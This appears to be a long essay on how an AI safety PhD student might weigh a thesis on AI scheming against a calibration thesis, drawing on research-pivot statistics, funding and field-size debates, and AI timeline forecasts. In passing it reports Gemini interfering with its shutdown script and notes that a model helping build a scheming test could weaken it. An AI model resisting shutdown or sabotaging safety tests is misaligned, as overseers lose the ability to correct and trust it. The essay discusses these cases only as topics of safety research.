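Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work. The study appeared in *Nature* and covers 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by researchers with at least five publications. To measure how far a paper moves, Hill and colleagues compare the journals it cites with the journals its author cited in papers from the previous three years:

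pivot size = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here, a is the list of how often the new paper cites each journal, and b is the same list for the earlier papers. The result is 0 if the two have the same mix of journals and 1 if they have no journals in common. The table gives two invented examples, with 100 references on each side and broad groups of venues instead of individual journals.

| Kind of venue cited | Robustness papers | Then a jailbreak paper | Fairness papers | Then a scheming paper |
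|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 80 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Computer security | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Language processing | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The pivot size is 0.13 for a move from robustness to jailbreaks and 0.67 for a move from fairness to scheming. Both numbers would probably be higher with individual journals.

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. When researchers publish in a new field, using a list of 22 broad fields, the average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. An increase of that size is associated with a hit rate about two percentage points lower, a relative fall of roughly 40 per cent. For someone who writes ten papers after moving, a fall in the hit rate from 5 to 3 per cent would lower the chance of at least one hit from 40 to 26 per cent.

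Larger pivots also make it harder to publish at all, which may worry a student more than missing out on a hit paper. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with only about two-thirds of those with the largest.

Weaker researchers might change topic more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared researchers who had cited a later-retracted paper with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. The retraction gave the first group a reason to move, and afterward they moved further from their earlier work and had fewer hits than the second group. This makes it more likely that moving causes some of the loss. But a retraction also damages the knowledge those researchers had been building on, which a student who changes topic voluntarily keeps.

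The penalty appeared among younger and older researchers and in large and small teams. New co-authors seemed to reduce it but didn't remove it. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the study by an outside evaluator, praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The evaluator also thought the study had not looked closely enough at the benefits of moving.

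The measure has a particular problem in machine learning because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who cited only ICML 2024 in her last paper and only ICML 2026 in her next would get a pivot size of 1 without changing topic. Ten of the 153 narrower fields in the study had no negative link between pivot size and impact, and the three largest of those were small branches of computer science. The larger branches of computer science had the usual penalty.

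The five-publication requirement applies to a researcher's whole record, so the data include early moves by people who went on to publish more but leave out anyone who changed topic early and then stopped publishing. The study may therefore miss some of the worst outcomes for students. Other research also suggests that moving early may be a disadvantage. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with about 26 per cent more citations per paper, and the benefit was larger early in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switched less than others during their first 12 years and more than others after that.

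The second finding may have cause and effect reversed, with low output leading young scientists to change topic. As that paper acknowledges, they may switch because their first topic is dull or too hard to make progress on.

A student who moves from robustness to jailbreak defence probably loses little credibility. She can keep attacking her own work, even if she has to replace many of the attacks, and many of the same people will review her papers. Carlini made roughly this move, though he had an established reputation and colleagues at two of the largest AI companies.

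Moving from fairness research to scheming research is a bigger change. Experience with audits and contested definitions would help, but the student would need to learn new technical methods, find new collaborators and read a new literature, much of it published outside the conferences. She should expect a larger loss than the robustness student, and would perhaps publish little for a year or more.

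The 40 per cent figure isn't a direct estimate for either of them. It describes moves between fields as broad as computing and biology, and robustness, fairness and scheming would normally all count as computing. It is also based on citations, and a paper on scheming that few academics cite could still change how a company tests its next model. A calibration paper could be heavily cited because hundreds of other students need a baseline to beat.

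## Does adjacent work dilute effort on the core problems?

The charge of dilution combines three claims about the field. The first is that adjacent topics draw people away from the core problems, as when a student works on calibration instead of detecting scheming. The others are that money and attention follow those people, and that the word "safety" loses its meaning. The first claim matters most, because misdirected money and loose labels do harm mainly by changing what people work on.

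### How easy problems fill a field

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) gives a well-known account of how this happens. He thinks most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", or working on problems because they are easy to make progress on, like a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He offers two explanations.

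One way adjacent work can dilute effort is through selection. Suppose Alice and Bob are new researchers with a few months to spend on a problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob picks debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge a question they couldn't judge alone. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep funding him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether he has made human survival more likely.

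Suppose that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 30 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second get a result that lets them continue. After two years, about 32 people are still working on easy problems and four or five on hard ones, so 88 per cent of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, even if nobody was lazy or dishonest. As Wentworth says, the same shift would occur if the easy problems were the right ones.

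But Bob took nothing from Alice, because she would have left even if nobody had funded debate. Selection can fill a field with easy problems without drawing anyone away from the hard ones.

In Wentworth's other explanation, "flinching", a researcher does turn away from the hard problem. Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge, and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In the worst cases nobody would detect the problem, so nobody could learn from it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by adding an assumption that makes the problem manageable, saying that an easier version will still help a little, or hoping that near-term AI will do the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work helps,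 because the people around her act as if it does.

The student with two proposals knows that she would be choosing calibration to protect herself, so she isn't like Carol yet. She would become like Carol if, two papers later, she told people that calibration had been the more important problem all along.

### What Wentworth takes for granted

These models explain why most researchers might work on the wrong problems, but they don't show that most do. Wentworth says he assumes this, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He refers readers to his earlier posts and to an essay by Nate Soares, who goes through a range of research proposals and explains why he thinks they neglect a "hard bit" of the problem. Soares expects that a system's capabilities will at some point generalise much better than its alignment, which would probably break many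 of its earlier safety properties. A reader who doubts this has much less reason to agree that Bob is wasting his time.

Bob's topic is also an odd example for anyone using the argument against adjacent work, because debate is a form of scalable oversight, which most people would call a core problem. When a commenter asked about other lines of research, Wentworth said that existing work on scalable oversight and model organisms was basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. He was more positive about interpretability, which he said would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He would probably dislike the scheming thesis as well as the calibration thesis.

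Wentworth's remedy depends on the same judgement. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he says bring in fairly ordinary science undergraduates who can't see a way into the hard problems. He would rather recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and put them in a community mostly separate from the current one. One reviewer of his post replied that he was wrong about the technical background of participants in the MATS training programme. Undergraduates had made up only about a fifth of them in the previous four or so rounds.

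### When the easier problem is the right one

The same reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Carol's excuses resemble the ordinary problem-solving advice to add an assumption, solve the simpler version, then try to remove the assumption. The opposite mistake is to spend ten years on a deep problem that turns out to be irrelevant. Some theorists are presumably making this mistake now, since they disagree about which problems are the hard ones.

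*Focus on the Hardest Part First* argues against starting with the easy part of a problem. If a plan requires solving both an easy part and a hard part, and nobody ever solves the hard part, the work on the easy part is wasted. Starting with the easy part is most tempting when it gives quick feedback, because the researcher always feels that she is making progress. It still makes sense to start there if the work will help solve the hard part or show whether it can be solved.

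A lot depends on whether the plan really needs both. Suppose that A has an 80 per cent chance of being solved and C has a 5 per cent chance, independently. One researcher could raise A's chance to 90 per cent, and another could raise C's to 10 per cent:

| | Gain from working on A | Gain from working on C |
|---|---|---|
| The plan needs both A and C | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Either A or C is enough | 9.5 points | 1 point |

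*Gains are percentage points added to the plan's chance of success.*

Ordinary calibration can't replace a way of catching deception, so it looks like A in a plan that needs both. This is a much stronger objection to the student's original proposal than to the version in which a second model hides flaws from her add-on, because she would learn something about C from that experiment.

The researcher Leo Gao replied differently under Wentworth's post, pointing out that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of capabilities papers at NeurIPS are useless, yet capabilities have advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that he worries less about the amount of poor work than about its being the most popular. Gao replied that this had been true of capabilities too, since many academics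 disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on scaling laws.

Gao is right that many weak papers don't prove a field is stuck, but the comparison with capabilities research is too reassuring. Companies could find out which neglected idea worked by training a larger model and testing what it could do. No one can test a method for controlling superintelligence that way before it is needed, so good safety research could go unnoticed for longer.

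Another reviewer liked much of the post but thought that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. This is a good defence of a student who finds calibration fascinating, but a weak one of a student who would rather study scheming and picks calibration because peer reviewers know how to judge it.

### Who has actually moved

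*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, compared with an estimate of about 300 in 2022. The headcounts in its list of active organisations add up to 122 people at organisations categorised under interpretability, 11 under control and eight under agent foundations.

This gives only weak support to Wentworth, who wants more theory of the agent foundations kind, because the list puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 of the people it counts at Anthropic, for example, go under interpretability. The numbers are also partly guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output.

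The biggest agent foundations group on the list was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with ten researchers that is listed as closing in 2024. The same analysis lists a five-person MIRI advocacy team that started that year. This resembles Alice's departure for governance more than researchers leaving for interpretability. The field roughly doubled in three years, so many of the people now working on popular topics probably never worked on unpopular ones. The totals don't show what they would have done otherwise.

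### What ordinary academics contribute

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, had nearly the opposite worry, that people who care about catastrophe were overlooking most of the useful work. Dedicated safety researchers were few and academic AI was enormous, so even if only a small fraction of ordinary research helps with controlling very powerful AI, the total might match what the specialists produce. Leech was a PhD student and declared this as a conflict of interest.

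He estimated the safety-relevant share of academic AI research, SR, as

SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL

where

- C is the share of academic AI work that is on capabilities;
- S is the share that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems;
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety (a single quantity, not C times S);
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

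The first term covers capabilities research that happens to help, such as making a classifier less sensitive to noise. The second covers work that people already call safety. Multiplying SR by the number of academics in the field gives a headcount.

Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. Take 90,000, and suppose for illustration that C is 80 per cent, S is 5 per cent, and CS and SL are both 10 per cent. Then

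SR = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.013,

which comes to 1,170 people. They aren't trying to prevent a catastrophe, so Leech assumed that a unit of their work is 80 per cent less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem. That leaves the equivalent of 234 dedicated researchers. A round-up of the dedicated field's work in 2019, which he cites, covered about 110.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied in the first comment that the discount was probably too small. He gave Leech's view roughly a 30 per cent chance of being about right. He thought that alignment probably needs really focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. The answer changes quickly as the discount rises:

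| Discount on adjacent academic work | Equivalent dedicated researchers | Compared with the 110 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 234 | About twice as many |
| 90.6% | 110 | Equal |
| 95% | 59 | About half |
| 99% | 12 | About a tenth |

Shlegeris also guessed that the specialists did about 70 per cent of the valuable work. With the illustrative values above, the academics' 30 per cent would equal the work of about 47 dedicated researchers, which implies a discount of 96 per cent.

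Leech's own examples gave Shlegeris some support. He listed nine academic contributions from a span of about two decades, including adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from how they behave). He also named two pieces of work by specialists, both from 2019, that he considered more significant. Leech replied that he had just happened to come across those nine. He later said he thought his post's numbers were wrong and its argument sound.

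The formula makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. SL, the overlap, multiplies both terms, so it scales the result just as the discount does. With a 10 per cent overlap and an 80 per cent discount, 2 per cent of short-term safety work counts. Someone who thinks academics aren't considering catastrophe might lower SL to 1 per cent and also raise the discount to 99 per cent. Making both changes cuts the estimate by a factor of 200, while making only one would cut it by a factor of 10 or 20.

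Another commenter on Leech's post was unsure whether ignorance of catastrophic risk makes research 10 per cent or 98 per cent less useful. If the true figure is close to 98, the commenter said, there is a lot to gain from getting academics to do the work for the right reasons. Reducing the loss from 98 to 80 per cent would make the same research ten times as useful. A student who worries about catastrophic risk has an advantage over the average academic because she can choose the one calibration experiment in ten that bears on deception, provided she still wants to when she designs it.

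Leech's total doesn't settle whether adjacent work dilutes effort on the core problems. Even if adjacent work adds the equivalent of 234 specialists, it could also have drawn away 300 people who would otherwise have become specialists.

### Whose money it is

The claim that money follows people to adjacent topics shows dilution only if that money would otherwise have gone to core work. If a safety funder with ten stipends gives four to calibration, it has only six left for other research. A grant for calibrating medical scanners, however, would never have funded research on scheming.

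A commenter on Leech's post, who deployed AI models in hospital radiology clinics, thought that safety funders were making this mistake. The commenter said that every company deploying such models struggles with unfamiliar inputs and has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Yet as more academics and companies took up this work, safety funders had, in the commenter's view, also moved towards it and away from agent foundations. The commenter knew the commercial side firsthand but had only heard about the funders' reasons.

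*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a PhD student in Amsterdam, predicted that public interest would bring many more academics and academic grants into the field. One commenter expected most of the new money to go to stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs, to bias and privacy, and to traditional hazard analysis for machines with AI parts. The commenter couldn't imagine publishing enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with everyone's interests.

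Other commenters on the post suggested that philanthropists who worry about catastrophe should usually leave projects that are likely to win ordinary academic grants to those funders, and look for projects that the mainstream finds unfashionable. They also suggested that academics could try ordinary funders first, because independent researchers have fewer places to apply. A student who follows this advice can write a thesis on calibration without taking funding from researchers who work on scheming.

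The selection effect suggests that funders could also pay researchers to write up failed attempts. Alice spent several months learning why a hard problem is hard, then left with apparently nothing to show for it. A funder could have paid her for another month to write down what she tried and where it failed. The next person would start from there, and Alice would have had an output.

Attention is harder to trace than money. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. He meets two safety thinkers, one who believes racing is incompatible with safety and one whose views can, with some stretching, be reconciled with racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views. This parallels the Alice and Bob example, with theories of the danger in place of research topics, and it could happen even if every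 PhD student worked on scheming.

### When core research turns into product safety

Core work can drift too. A critic writing in 2026 calls this the projection problem. Researchers who start from the danger of superintelligence have to run experiments on current models, so tests for dangerous aims become tests of whether a product is ready for release, and overseeing a system smarter than people becomes monitoring a chatbot. They may not notice the change because the vocabulary stays the same.

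The critic thinks that this work is useful but that AI companies have every reason to pay for it themselves. If philanthropists worried about rogue self-driving cars paid researchers to make today's self-driving cars safer, the main result would be that people bought them sooner. Making current language models better behaved could likewise speed up their adoption, which pays for the next, more dangerous generation.

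The critic also distinguishes a misaligned model, which has its own aims, from a failure to align a model, which may involve no aims. A model given two conflicting instructions has to break one, and an observer can easily describe this as rebellion. For example, Gemini interfered with its shutdown script, but stopped once it was clear which instruction took priority. A thesis on scheming that never makes this distinction would be labeled as work on a core problem but might measure only confusion.

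The argument from commercial incentives is a fair warning about research that companies would do anyway, but it goes too far if it treats all testing of current models that way. A company wants to prevent failures that its customers notice, but it has less reason to search for deception that would stay hidden until after the model was sold, or to publish what it finds. The argument also applies more strongly to the calibration add-on than to a scheming test. The critic's view that current models are too inconsistent for long-term deception becomes weaker as models become able to follow a plan for longer.

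### What people hear when they hear "safety"

Safety work based on hazard analysis, like the checks on an aircraft before it may fly, has long received funding, though many effective altruists hadn't noticed. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that the University of York had a laboratory for safe autonomy and that the American defence research agency DARPA had a programme on assured autonomy. Yet people who complain that academics have watered down the word "safety" tend to assume that it once belonged to those who worry about extinction.

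Under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, a calibration thesis counts as safety research, so it can't dilute the field. But using "safety" this loosely does real harm, because a funder can't tell from the label how many people are working on scheming.

Leech noted in 2020 that the Stanford Center for AI Safety worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 20 people from the centre in its total of about 600. The centre may have changed its focus since 2020, and 20 people are only about 3 per cent of the total. But a reader who takes the 600 as the number of people trying to prevent a catastrophe cannot tell how many other entries are like this one.

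An inflated count of safety researchers can make the core problems look less neglected than they are, which may lead a student or donor to go elsewhere. Inflating the count deliberately is safetywashing, but accidental inflation is easy to fix by naming the problem the researchers study. For example, "twelve people at this university study whether models deceive their overseers" can't mislead readers the way "forty people work on AI safety" can.

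### What would she have done instead?

Whether an adjacent thesis takes effort from the core problems depends on what the student would otherwise have done. Suppose she has four years for research, and a year of calibration work is worth either 20 per cent of a year of core work (Leech's discount of 80 per cent) or 5 per cent (the harsher discount of 95 per cent).

| Without the calibration thesis, she would have | Change at an 80% discount | Change at a 95% discount |
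|---|---|---|
| Worked on scheming for four years | −3.2 years | −3.8 years |
| Worked on scheming for one year, then moved to governance | −0.2 years | −0.8 years |
| Worked on capabilities | +0.8 years | +0.2 years |
| Left research for a job in finance | +0.8 years | +0.2 years |

*Changes are in years of core work or its equivalent. The table gives no value to governance work and ignores any harm from capabilities work.*

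Adjacent work takes effort from the core problems only in the first two rows, where the student would otherwise have worked on them. The second row, Alice's case, shows an awkward consequence of Wentworth's argument. If most people who try a hard problem soon give up, easier topics draw less effort away from hard ones than they seem to, because few of the people working on easy topics would have kept working on hard ones.

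In the third row, the benefit is probably larger than the table shows, because there is also one fewer capabilities researcher. Leech thought that directly reducing investment in capabilities was prohibitively hard, but that a large and respectable academic field of alignment was one way to replace some of that work. The benefit disappears if the student's "safety" thesis mostly makes models more capable. Another commenter on his post suspected that much academic research does this.

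The same reasoning works for a whole group of students. Let q be the share of those on adjacent topics who would otherwise have spent the same years on core problems, and d the discount. The average change for each student-year is

(1 − d) − q.

At a discount of 80 per cent, core work loses overall if more than one in five of them would otherwise have done it, and at 95 per cent the threshold falls to one in twenty. Nobody has measured this share, q. It is probably low across machine learning, since most of the growth in safety papers comes from outside the safety organisations, but it could easily be above half among students with a safety fellowship.

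For the student with two proposals, q is close to 1 because she has written out a scheming project and would pursue it if she didn't choose calibration. Choosing calibration therefore does take effort away from the core problems, unless she would soon have given up on scheming. The loss is smaller if someone else takes her place. An advisor with one funded position on scheming will offer it to the next applicant, and the loss is then only the difference between what the two students would contribute. But no one will replace her if she was the only person in her department who wanted to work on scheming.

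A funder can look up what the applicants it rejected two years earlier are working on now. This is more reliable than asking current applicants what they would do without the grant, since they know which answer helps them. If most of the rejected applicants who proposed calibration now work on advertising or trading, funding more calibration theses would divert little effort from the core problems. If they work on scheming, rejecting them helped the field, because the grants would have kept them from a core problem.

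## Working out what the hedge is worth and keeping the way back open

The student may accept a less useful thesis because she expects it to lead to a better job. To judge that trade, she has to compare whole careers and allow for the chance that she never returns to research on scheming.

### A comparison with illustrative numbers

Let one unit be a year of core work in a well-run team. Let T be how many more years human research on the danger will matter. The thesis takes five years, and all the other inputs are illustrative.

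A scheming thesis under an advisor who knows little about the subject is worth 0.4 a year, or 2 in total. It leads to core work afterwards with probability 0.3. A calibration thesis is worth 0.2 a year, or 1 in total. When she finishes it, the student still wants to switch with probability 0.7. If she does, she finds a post with probability 0.8 and loses 10 per cent of her effectiveness because the topic is new to her. Each later year is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 on average. For T of five years or more,

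scheming thesis = 2 + 0.3(T − 5)

calibration thesis = 1 + 0.504(T − 5)

The scheming thesis starts one unit ahead, and after year five the gap closes by 0.204 a year. The two break even when T is 5 + 1/0.204, or about ten years. If T is less than five years, only the thesis years count, and the scheming thesis is worth twice as much.

If the chance that she still wants to switch falls from 0.7 to 0.5, each later year after calibration is worth 0.36. The gap then closes by only 0.06 a year, and break-even moves to about 22 years. If the chance is below about 0.42, calibration never breaks even. The break-even point is this sensitive because it depends on the difference between two fairly similar guesses.

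| One change to the starting numbers | Break-even T |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 years |
| She still wants to switch with probability 0.5 | 21.7 years |
| She finds a core post with probability 0.6 | 17.8 years |
| Switching costs her 40 per cent of her effectiveness | 32.8 years |
| The scheming thesis leads to core work with probability 0.4 | 14.6 years |
| Good supervision makes the scheming thesis worth 0.8 a year | 19.7 years |
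| The calibration thesis is worth only 0.05 a year | 13.6 years |
| The calibration thesis is worth 0.3 a year | 7.5 years |

The last row might describe the version of her project in which a second model tries to fool the add-on. Making the adjacent thesis more relevant helps her whatever the value of T.

### Evidence and guesses

Only the length of the thesis rests on good data. The 0.2 for calibration comes from an 80 per cent discount that Leech assumed rather than measured. The 10 per cent loss from switching looks optimistic compared with the pivot-penalty study, though moving from calibration to scheming is a smaller change than the moves that produced the study's 40 per cent figure.

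Nobody seems to have measured how many students still want to switch after five years. On a 2021 panel run by AI Safety Support, which advised people entering the field, the doctoral student Lewis Hammond said he knew a number of people who were strongly interested in safety but were doing other AI research for their PhDs and planned to switch to safety later. So some students do make this plan, but the panel took place before anyone could say how it had worked out.

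A guess of 0.7 for the chance of still wanting to switch after five years means that about 7 per cent of those still interested lose interest each year, and a guess of 0.5 means about 13 per cent. Neither rate seems extreme for people in their twenties who spend every working day with colleagues who care about something else. Motivation can fade in a core safety topic too, as it did for the researcher who quit a safety PhD in Germany.

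The calculation also counts every change of heart as a loss. But the hedge has worked as the student wanted if she stays in calibration because she has found good evidence that scheming is easy to prevent, though not if she stays because her friends, her citations and her next grant are all there.

The most doubtful assumption is that the student who wrote about calibration would find a post more easily than the one who wrote about scheming. If the scheming student is also 70 per cent likely to want core work at the end, an overall chance of 0.3 means that she finds a post only 43 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the calibration student. These figures favour calibration too heavily, because a team that studies scheming would presumably like to hire someone who has studied it. 80,000 Hours advises that a PhD topic which seems useful for AI safety is probably better for a safety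 career, other things being equal. If both students had a 43 per cent chance of a post, calibration would never catch up with scheming.

The generous assumption could still be right for a particular student. Two years of failed experiments under an advisor who can't help might leave her with no papers and a lukewarm reference. She should consider whether that is likely in her department before she uses the 0.3.

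### Putting current forecasts into T

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028 and 10,000 hours, roughly a five-year thesis, around the middle of 2029, well before the student finishes hers.

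Measurement error in the horizons would make little difference to those dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a date by about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had tested stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

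It is less clear that the benchmark reflects ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's work with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

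Forecasters disagree by more than a decade. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By "superhuman" they mean roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.

Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

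OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why he expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, Erdil gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI research speeds itself up explosively within three years. He thinks the evidence for that feedback loop is still too weak to justify much confidence.

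| If human research stops mattering at | T | Scheming thesis | Calibration, 0.7 still want to switch | Calibration, 0.5 still want to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end of 2027, the latest date in the Lifland and colleagues forecast | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The start of 2030, after Patel | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The start of 2040, Erdil's median | 13 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
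| The end of 2051 | 25 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 8.2 |

*Values are in years of core work in a well-run team.*

The top rows probably make T too short, because human research may still be useful after an automated researcher arrives. OpenAI plans for its system to work under human supervision, and says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to release models. Someone would also have to check whether the automated researcher was scheming. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasters, thinks that without a substantial slowdown people will probably lose control within a couple of years. If he is right, T could be as short as those rows assume.

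If the student believes any of the top three rows, she should question the PhD as well as the topic. A safety job she could start now would be worth up to 3 by the beginning of 2030, compared with 1.2 for the scheming thesis. 80,000 Hours argues that how well a PhD suits someone usually matters more than timelines, partly because forecasts are so uncertain. But it was considering transformative AI by the end of the 2030s, which is close to Erdil's date, and its argument is much weaker for a student who expects transformative AI in 2029.

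She can average across forecasters instead of choosing one. If she gives even odds to T = 2 and T = 20, the scheming thesis is worth 3.65 on average and the calibration thesis 4.48, using the starting numbers. Calibration is worth more because the long scenario contains so many more years of work. If the chance that she will still want to switch is 0.5, the calibration thesis falls to 3.4 and the scheming thesis is worth more.

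These averages assume that a year of work is equally valuable in both scenarios, which may be wrong. If AI becomes dangerous in two years, few people will have had time to prepare, so an extra researcher could matter more. With the starting numbers, the scheming thesis comes out ahead again if a year of work is worth more than about five times as much in the short scenario as in the long one.

### If ordinary machine learning skills lose value

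A calibration thesis protects the student from unemployment only if employers are still hiring calibration researchers in 2031. The same progress that shortens T could remove those jobs. If there is an even chance of that, the fallback is worth about half as much to her as it would have been.

AI already does part of this work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

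Models seem to be weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction.

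This weakens the case for calibration as a hedge. Calibration experiments are quick and give a clear score, so they are among the tasks that companies can most easily train agents to do. If an agent can produce the experiments for a decent calibration paper over a weekend, an employer will learn much less about an applicant from three such papers. Knowing which failures are worth looking for would still set her apart, but Gleave thinks PhDs teach this poorly.

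Companies that hand more work to agents will want to know when the agents are likely to be wrong, so demand for calibrated monitors could grow even as routine experiments require less human work. That growth would help a student who can decide what a monitor should catch more than one who can lower its calibration error by another point.

*What will be left for us to work on?*, an ICML keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026), sets out the choice facing researchers. If AI will soon replace everything they do, it may make sense to earn as much as possible first. If it will amplify their abilities, as Narayanan believes, now is the best time to build skills that complement it, including taste and judgement. Anyone who prioritizes earning and turns out to be wrong about AI may have missed the best years for learning those skills.

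The calibration thesis doesn't prepare the student especially well for a future in which AI replaces researchers or one in which it amplifies their work. If AI replaces researchers, a well-paid job now would protect her better than five years on a stipend. If it amplifies their work, she needs practice at choosing problems, and a project on AI scheming would give her plenty.

Automation also makes the scheming project less risky. If agents can write the test code and run the first experiments, she might find out in two months instead of two years that her idea doesn't work, and still have time to try another. She would have to check their work carefully, because a model that helps build a test for scheming could also weaken it.

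### Why a sensible hedge can be costly for the cause

If T is eight years, the starting numbers give 2.9 years of core work for the scheming thesis and about 2.5 for the calibration thesis. The student might happily give up the extra 0.4 of a year for a more secure career. She has rent to pay and only one career, and nobody will compensate her if the scheming project fails.

If 100 students make the same choice, the cause loses 39 years of core work and gains very little security in return. If all 100 had written scheming theses, about 30 would have gone on to core work. If their outcomes were independent, the number would fall between 21 and 39 about 95 per cent of the time. The total is therefore fairly predictable even though each student takes a large risk, unless something like a collapse in funding affects everyone at once.

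A field can prepare for uncertainty about which problem matters by working on several at once, which a single student can't do as well. It can have 30 people on scheming, 30 on scalable oversight and 10 on calibration. It can also support some projects that are useful only if AI arrives by 2029 and others that need until 2040. But if every student tries to protect herself by choosing the topic that looks safest, the field ends up with 100 calibration theses and is unprepared if a different problem turns out to matter.

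A funder could take on much of the student's risk by promising a year's salary to anyone whose core thesis leaves her without a job. The funder would pay only when a project went badly, and could budget for that. The promise might attract people who would have failed at any topic, so the funder would need to select students carefully at the start and check that they had made a serious attempt.

### Arranging the thesis

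Without that kind of insurance, the student can still hedge by spending less than five years on it. Her choice of advisor comes first because it limits her other choices. Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, says the best mentor may well work outside alignment. But a PhD is long and AGI timelines may be short, so the mentor should be excited about supervising some research relevant to alignment. A famous advisor who merely tolerates her project on scheming may be a worse choice than a less famous one who will argue about it with her every week.

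Applicants can find out a lot by talking to an advisor's current and former students. On the AI Safety Support panel, Pablo Moreno recommended asking them how happy they are and how much freedom they have. More specific questions would help too:

- Has anyone in the group changed topic after the second year, and what happened?
- Can students write papers with people outside the university?
- Who actually supervises them from week to week? Hammond warned that in a busy professor's lab it may be the postdocs.

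Stephen Casper told the same panel that students can put too much weight on finding an advisor who works explicitly on AI safety and too little on the other people in the lab. A student who already has an advisor can look for a second one or for a postdoc who knows the literature on scheming.

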